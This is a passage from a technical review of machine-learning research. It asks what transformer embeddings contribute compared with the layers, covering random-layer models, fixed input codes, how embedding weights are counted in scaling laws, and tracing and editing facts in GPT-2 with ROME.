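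- Parenthesis balancing: decide whether every bracket in a string of up to 60 has a partner.

The table shows median test accuracy over ten runs of two-layer models.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
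| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

At width 1,024, embedding-only training adjusted between 90,000 and 627,000 weights, depending on the task, while 25.2 million layer weights stayed random. On decimal addition, these models beat the 53.0% scored by a fully trained LSTM, an older recurrent design.

The failures at width 16 are not equally informative. Modular addition is the clearest case, because training the layers raised the score from 1.3% to 97.2%. The fully trained narrow model also failed the needle task. Picking one of the values in the input at random would score about 13%, so neither narrow model had learned to find the right one. Parenthesis balancing is a rather easy test, since a transformer whose attention could only add up the vectors of earlier tokens scored 97.3% on it.

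Zhong and Andreas also trained the tables separately. Training only the output embedding reached 17.7% on the needle task and 27.3% on decimal addition. Training only the two input tables gave 100% on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, modular addition, the model fitted 68.3% of its training examples but got 1.2% of the test examples right, so that task needed both the input and output tables to be trained. With random positional embeddings, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 48.5%, presumably because column addition depends on lining up the digits.

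### Subspace selection

It may seem odd that random layers can add at all. But the output of a layer depends on its input vectors as well as its weights. In an attention head, the score that decides how much token i draws on token j is

score(i, j) = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' current vectors and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Freezing the layers fixes the two matrices, but training can still move the vectors until the scores come out right. A model of width 1,024 has many directions to choose from, and in some small set of them the random layers may happen to compute something useful. Zhong and Andreas call the search for such a set subspace selection.

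To test this explanation, they measured how much of the variation in a model's vectors lay along its ten most important directions. In the random-layer model for modular addition, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation at the input and 44.7% after the second layer, compared with 42.0% and 13.8% in the fully trained model. The ten most variable individual neurons (single coordinates of the vector) accounted for less than 4% in the random-layer model. Its useful directions are therefore spread across the whole vector, whereas a winning ticket keeps some weights and deletes others. The pattern reversed after the first layer on the needle task, where ten directions explained 83.5% of the variation in the fully trained model and only 30.0% in the random-layer model.

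If embedding-only training works by finding a small useful subspace, it should fail when a task needs many dimensions at once. None of the four tasks does. A two-layer transformer can do modular addition with as few as six. Zhong and Andreas therefore designed a circuit-imitation test in which they controlled the number of dimensions. They generated a random three-layer transformer as a target, then trained the embeddings of a second random model to reproduce the target's predictions on random strings of 40 tokens. Their measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

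KL = Σ p_target log(p_target / p_imitator)

which is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Random models could imitate only targets that were much narrower or shallower than themselves, while fully trained models did much better.

This test is the best evidence for subspace selection because it varies the factor that should matter if the explanation is right. The measurements of variation show only that the vectors are concentrated, which could have other causes. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, suggest one. Vectors tend to become more alike as they pass through random attention layers, leaving fewer distinct directions. If so, some of the concentration is damage that the embeddings have to compensate for.

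There is also a mathematical result that looks much more favourable to embeddings. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, proved that a wide enough transformer with fixed random layers can reproduce any smaller transformer with the same number of layers and attention heads, if someone chooses the right input embedding. The main proof covers models that have only attention in their layers. With H heads (at least two), L layers, d dimensions per head and inputs of dimension d_in, a sufficient width is

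m = [2H(H^L − 1)/(H − 1)] d + H^L d_in

The proof covers every route information can take through the heads. With H heads in each of L layers, there are H^L routes. Each route has its own block of the embedding, which stores the target's weights for that route in encoded form, and the fixed layers only have to read the right block at the right time.

For two heads, three layers, d = 28 and d_in = 30, the formula gives a practical width of 1,024. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads, 12 layers and a width of 768, H^L alone is about 8.9 trillion. Liu and colleagues also proved that any construction copying the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least H^(L/2), which is about 3 million for this GPT-2.

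They suggest that much of a transformer's expressive power may lie in its input representation. The theorem only weakly supports this for models of realistic depth, because the embedding can replace the trained layers only by containing a description of them, which requires enormous width. An embedding that works may also be hard to find by training. In attention-only models with random layers, training both embeddings gave 30.5% accuracy on a task that requires two successive look-ups in the preceding text, where guessing gives 20%. Adding skip connections and normalisation raised this to 85.7%, even though the proof does not cover standard normalisation.

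*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) goes further and trains nothing. It proves that a suitable soft prompt, a sequence of freely chosen input vectors, can make a random one-layer transformer compute a weighted average of stored examples, with more weight on examples closer to the new input. But the prompt has one vector for each example and supplies all the information about the examples. The random weights compare the new input with them.

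### Storage and fluent text

Addition follows a rule, so a model can get every answer right without storing many separate facts. To test storage, Zhong and Andreas generated a random table of 512² = 262,144 entries, each linking a pair of numbers to a third number between 1 and 512. There is no pattern to find, and each entry takes log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The measure of storage is

bits per parameter = (9 × 512² × accuracy) / (number of trainable weights)

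A fully trained two-layer model of width 128 memorised 80.5% of the entries, or 2.88 bits per trainable weight. With random layers, the same model memorised 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trainable weight.

Dividing by trainable weights favors the random-layer model because it leaves out that model's 396,800 frozen weights. Leaving them out is reasonable, since anyone could regenerate them from the random seed. Counting them would reduce the model's figure to 0.16.

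The gap is also larger than the extra trainable weights alone would suggest. Unfreezing the layers added 396,800 trainable weights and 1.79 million memorised bits, or about 4.5 bits per added weight, well above the fully trained model's average of 2.88. The most natural explanation is that the embeddings hold more usable information once the layers can learn to read them. Zhong and Andreas conclude from the memorisation test that input embeddings can hold much of a model's knowledge, but a model that recalls 4.5% of a table is weak evidence for this.

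Dong and colleagues repeated the memorisation task and froze only some of the layer weights. They trained the embeddings every time.

| Frozen weights | Accuracy | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.98 |
| Query and key matrices | 69% | 2.25 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the feed-forward weights did the most harm. The full model had memorised the whole table, so its true capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits. All these figures come from very small models and random associations, and a fact that appears in many different sentences in a large model's training data may be stored quite differently. The results of the two experiments still agree on the narrower question of whether trained embeddings can make up for untrained layers.

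Modeling ordinary language requires both storage and rules. Zhong and Andreas trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Full training reached a loss of 1.35, while training only the embeddings at width 512, with the other layers left random, reached 2.64. In terms of perplexity (e raised to the loss), the fully trained model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4 equally likely tokens, and the random-layer model among 14. The random-layer model's sentences were mostly grammatical, and its story stayed with a character called Max and his tower of blocks. But it also produced lines such as "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower", and events did not follow from one another.

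The random-layer model had about 10 million trainable weights but did only about as well as a fully trained model of width 32 with 0.7 million, nearly all of which are also embedding weights. By the formula 12Ld², the narrow model's layers hold about 25,000 weights if it has two layers and 49,000 if it has four. Training those layer weights helped about as much as adding more than nine million trained embedding weights around random layers. Random-layer models with two layers did better than those with four.

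Frozen layers can be much more useful if they have already been trained. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) froze six layers from Google's Gemma 4 31B and trained small linear maps at the input and output to add binary numbers. The system got 20.9% of the bits wrong, compared with 38% for six frozen random layers of the same width and 50% for guessing. In a simulated robot task with cubes, a single trained Gemma layer averaged 60% success and a random one about 1%. The trained layer's results varied widely, with two of the three runs peaking at 96% and 88% and the third failing completely. The addition result is steadier and fits the TinyStories comparison. Since the Gemma layers were frozen too, the random layers' main handicap is their lack of training.

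### Replacing the input embedding with a fixed code

The opposite experiment takes away the learned input vectors and trains the layers. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, used a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Sixteen binary digits are enough to give each token a different code, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and 2¹⁵ is too few. Digit j of the code for token number t is

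cⱼ(t) = ⌊t / 2ʲ⌋ mod 2, for j = 0 to 15

Token 5, for example, gets the code 1, 0, 1 followed by thirteen zeros. The model's width is 2,048, so Bochkov repeated the code 128 times to fill the input vector. Training never changes these vectors. They identify each token but contain almost nothing about what it means or how people use it.

The layers then have to do the work that an embedding table normally does. When a matrix in the first layer multiplies the repeated code, the result is a sum of up to sixteen learned vectors, one for each digit that equals 1. An ordinary model can adjust the vector for "cat" without changing any other token's vector, but here a change to any of the sixteen shared vectors affects thousands of tokens. The nonlinear parts of the layers have to learn to tell those tokens apart.

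Bochkov trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One had an ordinary learned input table. Of the other four, one used the plain code, one used a recoded version that mixes the binary digits, one used the plain code with an extra transformer layer, and one used a normalised code that gives nearly all tokens vectors of the same length. All five had a trained, untied output embedding. The table gives their accuracy on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

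| Input | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 57.79% | 47.72% | 72.69% |
| Plain code | 52.40% | 42.75% | 70.51% |
| Recoded | 51.44% | 42.29% | 71.16% |
| Plain code, extra layer | 52.85% | 42.85% | 70.46% |
| Normalised code | 53.34% | 44.52% | 71.49% |

Guessing would score 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on PIQA. The fixed-code models kept 81–86% of the learned model's margin over guessing on HellaSwag and 90–95% on PIQA. The PIQA differences are small enough that they could come from the particular choice of test questions, but the HellaSwag and LAMBADA differences are too large for that.

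These results could still depend on luck in training, because Bochkov trained each large model only once. All four fixed-code models scored lower than the learned-table model, but all four comparisons use the same run of that model, so if that run was lucky, every gap is too wide.

Results from partway through training suggest that the learned table's benefit is more than a head start. On LAMBADA, the learned model's lead over the plain code grew from 3.3 points after 48 billion tokens to 5.0 after 100 billion, and its lead over the normalised code grew from 1.5 to 3.2. On HellaSwag the leads grew only slightly. The best fixed-code model scored 53.34% on HellaSwag after 100 billion tokens, while the learned model had already reached 54.24% after 48 billion. On LAMBADA, the normalised code's score after 100 billion tokens was about a point higher than the learned model's after 48 billion.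 Very roughly, giving up the learned table lowered scores as much as halving the training data would.

The learned table has 100.7 million weights, 5.6% of its model's total, so the fixed-code models might have done worse simply because they were smaller. But adding a layer to a fixed-code model restored about two thirds of the missing weights and barely changed the HellaSwag and LAMBADA scores. The weights seem to help more when they give each token its own trainable vector than when they form an extra layer.

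Tokenisers usually give low numbers to common tokens, so the plain code contains some information about token frequency. The recoded version mixes the digits, which should hide most of that information, and this lowered scores on HellaSwag and LAMBADA by at most a point.

These models are weak by current standards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, all five scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their similar scores are no evidence that fixed codes preserve factual knowledge.

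### Smaller models and other codes

Bochkov's *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (May 2026) also compares fixed and learned inputs, in models with about half a billion weights. Each kind of input had three training runs. Average perplexity on held-out text was 2.44 for the learned table, 2.36 for the plain fixed code and 2.39 for a recoded version that trained on slightly fewer tokens. The October paper reports the same figures.

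The study seems to have found no clear difference between the fixed codes and the learned table. The fixed codes did slightly better, but the plain code's 3.3% advantage was smaller than the 4.5–4.8% variation among the three runs of each kind. The learned table scored higher on LAMBADA, at 22.4% against 21.2%.

The reason for the gap at the larger scale is less obvious. One possibility is longer training. The smaller models saw about 17 billion tokens in some 5,200 updates, while the larger ones had more than 381,000 updates. A rare token's vector changes only when the token appears, so a learned table may need a long run before it helps. The widening LAMBADA gap fits this explanation. But the two studies also differed in model width, vocabulary and training text, and it is not yet known which of these differences was responsible.

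A binary code both freezes the input vectors and limits them to at most 16 dimensions, and neither study has a control that separates these effects. Either a learned table with 16 numbers per token, repeated in the same way, or a frozen table of random numbers at full width would separate them. If the learned 16-number table closed most of the gap, the gap would be due mainly to freezing.

An earlier paper by Bochkov, *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), used images of each token's written characters as frozen input vectors, then replaced the images with random black-and-white noise. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. Frozen vectors can therefore work without any useful content, though better ones may save a great deal of training.

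Kronecker embeddings are an attempt to supply useful content from spelling. In this method, introduced by Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, a fixed rule records which byte (roughly, which letter) occurs at each position in a token. For a token with bytes b₁ to b_L, the code is

κ = (1/√L) Σₚ byte(bₚ) ⊗ position(p)

Here "byte" and "position" are vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which combines them into one long vector with a single 1. The long vector can be pictured as a grid with a row for each of 256 possible bytes and a column for each of 16 positions. The token "run" marks three of the grid's 4,096 cells. One learned matrix, shared by all tokens, then converts the grid into a vector of the model's width, so this method still learns on the input side. In Shravan's experiment the matrix had 3.1 million weights, compared with 38.6 million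 in an ordinary embedding table.

Shravan trained GPT-2 models of the 124-million-weight size on 2.5 billion tokens, with three runs per method. The Kronecker models reached an average loss of 3.295, 2.5% lower than the ordinary models' 3.378. The variation between runs was far smaller than this, so the improvement looks real.

The cause of this result is much less certain. The ordinary models used weight tying, but the Kronecker models needed a separate output embedding because their spelling codes differ in length from the model's vectors. Training shapes a tied matrix mostly for its output role, so the ordinary models may have had poor input vectors. The Kronecker models also had 3.1 million more trainable weights overall. The experiment shows that a small model can do well without an adjustable input vector for each token, but without an untied baseline it can't show that spelling codes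 beat a learned input table.

Spelling codes may make a model less sensitive to typing errors. After a one-letter error in the prompt, the Kronecker model kept the same top prediction in 55.5% of 110 cases, compared with 47.3% for the ordinary model, though this was based on one run of each. The drawback is that similarly spelled words such as "compute" and "commute" get nearly the same code, so the layers have to separate them by context.

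Shravan also examined the learned tables of six public models with 135 million to 671 billion weights. The nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a full stop, and words like "running" and "runner" were not in the top five. If much of a learned table records that "Run" and "run" are the same word, it's easier to see why layers can work without one. But nearest neighbours are only a rough guide, since the layers may use finer differences between the vectors.

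### Why the two experiments are not mirror images

Both experiments trained the output embedding, so they don't cleanly compare training only the embeddings with training only the layers. In Bochkov's large models, the output embedding has 100.7 million weights, the same number as the input table that the fixed codes replaced. Each token therefore still has its own learned vector at the output. The results show that a model can do fairly well without learned input vectors, but not how well it could do without any learned token vectors.

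*Not all parameters are born equal* (Bogoychev, 2020) froze the embeddings, attention or feed-forward weights of a transformer at random values and trained the rest. Embeddings were the least important of the three for translation but the most important for language modelling. The translation result agrees with the 2019 finding that random tickets could lose many embedding weights.

Tied embeddings may explain why the language-modelling result seems to contradict the fixed-code results. Bochkov points out that Bogoychev's study included them. Freezing a tied matrix also freezes the output embedding, so the layers have to match their output to random vectors to predict the next token. That may be much harder than taking random vectors as input, which would explain why freezing embeddings did so much more damage there. A direct test would freeze the input embedding, the output embedding and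 then both in the same untied model.

Zhong and Andreas also froze a far larger share of the weights, about 98% or more in their width-1,024 models, while Bochkov's codes replaced 5.6%. We'd expect freezing more weights to do more harm even if all weights were equally useful. But the number of trainable weights doesn't explain the whole difference. Random-layer models stored about a seventh as much per trainable weight as fully trained ones, and on TinyStories they needed about fourteen times as many trainable weights to reach the same loss.

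Trained layers probably compensate for frozen embeddings better than trained embeddings compensate for frozen layers, at least at the sizes tested. Learned input vectors help, but trained layers can take over most of what they contribute. Trained embeddings can get random layers to carry out small algorithms, but they are a poor substitute for trained layers when a model has to store many facts or write fluently. This applies only to models trained from the start with one part fixed, because a finished model depends on its own input table.

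## Should embedding weights count when performance is predicted from model size?

Researchers often train many small models to predict how well a larger one will perform, and they have to decide whether to count embedding weights in a model's size. This choice can greatly change predictions made from models with fewer than about 100 million weights, but it makes little difference once models have many billions. Neither way of counting shows where in a model a particular ability is stored.

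### The choice of N

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on next-token prediction, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from training runs.

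The main use of the formula is to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees fewer tokens. The lowest loss comes from a model size that grows as

N ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β)

A smaller α gives a larger value of a, because when loss falls more slowly as models grow, more of any extra compute has to go into model size to keep the two terms in balance.

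In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated the exponent at about 0.5 and used their result to train Chinchilla. With ten times the compute, the optimal model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text by the first estimate, but 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much text by the second. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding weights from model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

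Kaplan and colleagues had good reason to exclude embedding weights from model size. They trained models with many combinations of depth and width. When they counted embeddings, models of the same size but different depths had clearly different losses. Nearly all the models fell on one curve once they excluded embeddings, apart from those with fewer than two layers or extreme shapes. In one of their smallest models, with two layers and a width of 128, the token table has about 6.4 million weights and the layers have about 0.4 million. Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that the embedding matrix could be made smaller without hurting performance.

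### Why small models gave a different exponent

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to this choice. If depth grows in proportion to width, the layers' weights grow with the cube of the width, while the embeddings grow only in proportion to it. Pearce and Song fitted this relationship to the Chinchilla models, which have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

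N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of non-embedding weights. Embeddings make up half the total when N is about 10 million. The table applies the formula to one model well below that point and one well above it.

| | Small model | Large model | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedding weights | 1M | 1B | 1,000 |
| Embedding weights | 4.7M | 47M | 10 |
| Total | 5.7M | 1.05B | 182 |
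| Embedding share | 83% | 4.5% | |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got A = 482 and α = 0.348 for the size term, A/N^α, where N is the total parameter count. The term is 2.15 for the small model and 0.35 for the large one, about a sixth as much. The large model has 182 times as many parameters as the small one if embeddings are counted, and 1,000 times as many if they are not. The same fall in the term therefore gives α = 0.348 with embeddings and α = 0.262 without them.

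Leaving out embeddings also lowers the compute estimate, 6ND, by 83% for the small model, so training that model on more text seems to take much less compute than it does. The best plan for a small budget then seems to be a small model trained for a long time. By Pearce and Song's equations, moving from the best small model to the best large one takes 141 times as much text if we count all the weights, but 17 times as much if we leave out the embeddings. Over this range, the exponent a averages 0.51 with all the weights and 0.71 without embeddings.

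When embeddings are left out, the best model size for a given amount of compute no longer follows a single power law. The equations give an exponent of about 0.76 for the smallest models, nearly 1 at around 2 million non-embedding weights, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.53 at a billion. The models in the 2020 study had between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding weights, so they covered the whole range over which the exponent shifts. When Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over this range and fitted one power law to them, they got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used.

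They also trained five models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million total weights. The exponent was 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were left out. With embeddings counted, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.58 when the learning-rate schedule and tuning were changed. The models are tiny, but the result agrees closely with the calculation.

### How much is due to the output matrix?

In an untied model, the parameter count that best matches compute includes the layers and the output embedding but not the input table, because input lookups need almost no compute. The total count includes that table, so it isn't an exact measure of compute either.

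Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used this count in a study of more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million weights. They first reproduced the 2020 method, including its omission of the output matrix. Kaplan and colleagues had originally measured an exponent of 0.88 and reduced it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.84 and 0.86 on two datasets before any such correction, and then fixed the problems one by one:

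- Counting the output matrix lowered the exponent to about 0.70.
- Shortening the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60.
- Tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model size brought it to 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other.

The output matrix therefore accounts for 38–48% of the total change. Pearce and Song attributed more of the change to parameter counting, but they started from the corrected figure of 0.73 and trained far smaller models. The larger study is better evidence of how much each cause contributed. It also suggests that much of the "embedding" problem was an error in measuring compute and had little to do with how much knowledge the embedding tables store.

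In a newer experiment, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) measured the effects of the two matrices separately. Their paper, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, covers models whose units communicate through on-or-off signals. They analysed the same training runs with three weight counts. The exponent was 0.75 when they counted only the layers, 0.62 when they added the output matrix and 0.56 when they also added the input table, so about two thirds of the change came from the output matrix. They used only four computing budgets and an unusual architecture, so the exact proportions may not hold for ordinary transformers.

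All three counts fitted their data equally well, so a good fit doesn't tell us which one to use. This may also explain an apparently conflicting result. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting parameters in models with 4 to 34 million weights, and each gave a reasonable scaling law. Tuning mattered far more than the choice of count, since they found no visible law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, and an accurate one only with 256. But they judged each law by how well it predicted loss, and two laws can predict loss about equally well yet disagree on how to divide a much larger compute budget.

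Researchers still use different conventions. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) leaves embeddings out of N, while *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) includes both the embedding and output matrices unless it states otherwise. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports "non-embedding" parameters that include the output matrix. Exponents from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking the definitions, especially if the models were small. For mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, the choice between total and active parameters for N matters far more.

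### Which count predicts larger models better?

Pearce and Song recommend counting all weights, partly because the total count gave nearly the same exponent in their tiny models as in the much larger Chinchilla study. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, concluded instead that embedding weights should be left out. They trained about 1,000 models and developed a formula, Farseer, in which the benefit of extra text depends on model size. The models in their main series had between 201 million and 6.4 billion non-embedding weights.

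Li and colleagues fitted Farseer twice, once counting embedding weights in the model size N and once leaving them out. The two versions gave similar predictions for models close in size to those used for fitting. For a much larger model with 25.1 billion weights, the version with embeddings had an error of 0.029, and the version without them had less than a quarter of that. They concluded that embedding weights may not add to a model's capacity in the same way as the weights in its layers.

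This comparison is a good practical reason to leave embeddings out when using Farseer, although it reports only one model with 25.1 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about what embedding weights contribute. Embeddings make up 40% of the smallest model in the main series and 6.4% of the largest, and their share should be even smaller in the test model. Its parameter counts with and without embeddings would then be almost the same, so the gap in accuracy must come mainly from differences in the shapes of the two fitted curves across the smaller models.

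All the models in the series also have the same vocabulary, and their width grows with their size. Each non-embedding count therefore corresponds to exactly one total count, and both counts rank the models in the same order. Any formula that predicts performance perfectly from one count could be rewritten to do so from the other. The test shows only that Farseer's particular formula extrapolates better from the non-embedding count.

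*Skaling* (2026), which used the same data, also suggests that the formula matters a great deal. It tested a simpler law on 112 high-compute Farseer runs held out from fitting. The law's average error was 0.60%, lower than Farseer's and about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's.

Pearce and Song's calculation has a similar weakness. It assumes that the Chinchilla formula is correct with total parameters, which mathematically implies that the non-embedding version must bend at small sizes. If the formula were exactly right for non-embedding parameters, the total-count version would bend. Their trained models are some evidence against this, but not much, since there were only five.

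The 2020 comparison of depths and widths is more informative about the value of embedding weights, because models with the same total could have very different amounts in their embeddings. In that comparison, the number of weights in the layers predicted loss better than the total did. But for the same non-embedding count, a wider model has fewer, wider layers as well as a larger embedding table, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the table.

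### Are Chinchilla's results robust to the count?

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues noticed that the sizes published for the Chinchilla models don't match their listed architectures. They worked out three possible sets of parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%, and refitted the scaling law with each. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best amount of training text stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

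All three sets of model sizes include embeddings, so this finding doesn't show whether including them matters. The standard formula and the one that best matched the published sizes differ in how they count attention weights. The finding shows that Chinchilla's results hold despite moderate errors that affect small and large models in roughly the same proportion.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the effect of adding the same number to every model's weight count, or subtracting it. They changed the counts by up to about 40 million, when the smallest model had 42 million weights. Across this range, α went from 0.199 to 0.481, and the best number of tokens per weight was no longer constant. Subtracting weights made larger budgets appear to need fewer tokens per weight, the same direction as the error in the 2020 estimate. Real embeddings grow with width, so a constant represents them only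 roughly, but this test is still closer to the embedding question than the comparison of the three counts.

### From loss to capability

Predicting performance from a single parameter count, N, assumes that every counted weight is equally useful and every other weight is useless. Neither assumption is likely to be true of embeddings. Pearce and Song argue for counting embeddings because these weights hold meaningful information. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that word vectors can be broken down into interpretable parts. Pearce and Song see no reason to exclude embeddings if they do more than convert tokens into vectors of the right size.

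Bochkov's fixed-code experiment supports them on this point, since an extra layer did little to make up for the missing input table. This result is compatible with the view that loss depends mainly on the size of the layers, because a model may benefit a lot from having a learned vector for each token but gain little from making those vectors longer. Researchers could test this by varying the size of the table while keeping the layers the same, and fitting a separate exponent for each.

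Even that experiment would measure only an average contribution to loss, because loss is averaged over all the tokens in the test text, most of which have nothing to do with, say, arithmetic or Catalan. Ten million extra embedding weights could lower the loss by improving the prediction of rare names without changing a model's arithmetic. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that they measured loss, not capability directly, and that most abilities people test without further training don't appear in models as small as theirs.

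Loss may still be a good guide to what a whole model can do. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ. If this is right, loss is less useful for locating capabilities within a model, because two models could have the same loss and the same arithmetic score while using quite different weights.

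## Within the transformer layers, which weights hold which abilities?

About 95% of the weights in the largest Gemma 3 model are outside the embeddings, so saying that an ability is "in the layers" barely narrows down its location. Researchers have looked for more precise locations by tracing individual facts, rewriting them, and removing selected parts of the layers. Factual recall depends heavily on the feed-forward parts, and one method of trimming their matrices harms arithmetic and factual recall much more than logical reasoning. Claims that a particular layer holds a particular fact, or that a single weight holds an ability, have much less support.

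### Feed-forward parts as memories

In the classic design, the feed-forward part has two thirds of each layer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that it works as a memory. If x is a token's current vector, the output of the feed-forward part, leaving out bias terms, is

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here K and V are the two matrices and f is the nonlinear function between them. Each row kᵢ of K is a key, and the matching row vᵢ of V is its value. When x points in a similar direction to a key, the layer adds a large multiple of that key's value to the running vector. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.

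The formula fits any two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, including random ones, so it doesn't show that the weights store anything. To look for evidence that they do, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in the lower nine layers mostly matched surface patterns, such as the word a text ends in, while keys in higher layers more often matched topics.

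To interpret the values, the researchers multiplied each one by the output embedding and noted which token scored highest. In the upper layers, this token matched the one that followed the training example that most strongly activated the corresponding key in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In the lowest ten layers, the two almost never matched. The method relies on the output embedding, so values in lower layers may hold information in a form that it can't decode.

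A single memory, meaning one key and its value, seldom contains a complete answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. More recently, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these memories with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into more readable features. The model may not need a memory even if it is readable, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

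### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, intervened on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". To find out which activations carry this fact, they ran the model three times, a method they called causal tracing:

1. Run the sentence normally and record the activations at every token and layer.
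2. Add random noise to the input embedding vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the activation at one token and layer with the recorded one. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

The effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

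Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward parts at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the sentence, just before the prediction.

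Meng and colleagues then held the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values while restoring activations in the lowest layers. Restoring these activations no longer helped, so their effect seems to depend on the feed-forward parts above them. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall what the model has learned about the Space Needle when they process the last token of its name. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it.

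### Rewriting the fact

Tracing measures activations, so Meng and colleagues also tested the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris by changing only the second feed-forward matrix in one middle layer. They treated this matrix, W, as a table of associations that maps a key vector k, representing the subject, to a value vector v, representing information recalled about it.

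The new key k\* is the average vector that enters W at the last token of "Space Needle", taken over a set of short random lead-ins. An optimiser then finds a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer while changing the model's general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records which key directions are common in Wikipedia text, and using it limits interference with other associations. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*. The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column vector and one row vector, but it can slightly alter every number in the matrix, about 10 million in GPT-2 XL.

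In tests on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in every case, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer inserted the facts equally well, but the model then preferred the right answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. ROME edits facts in one direction only, so after an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the statement beginning "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" needs a second edit.

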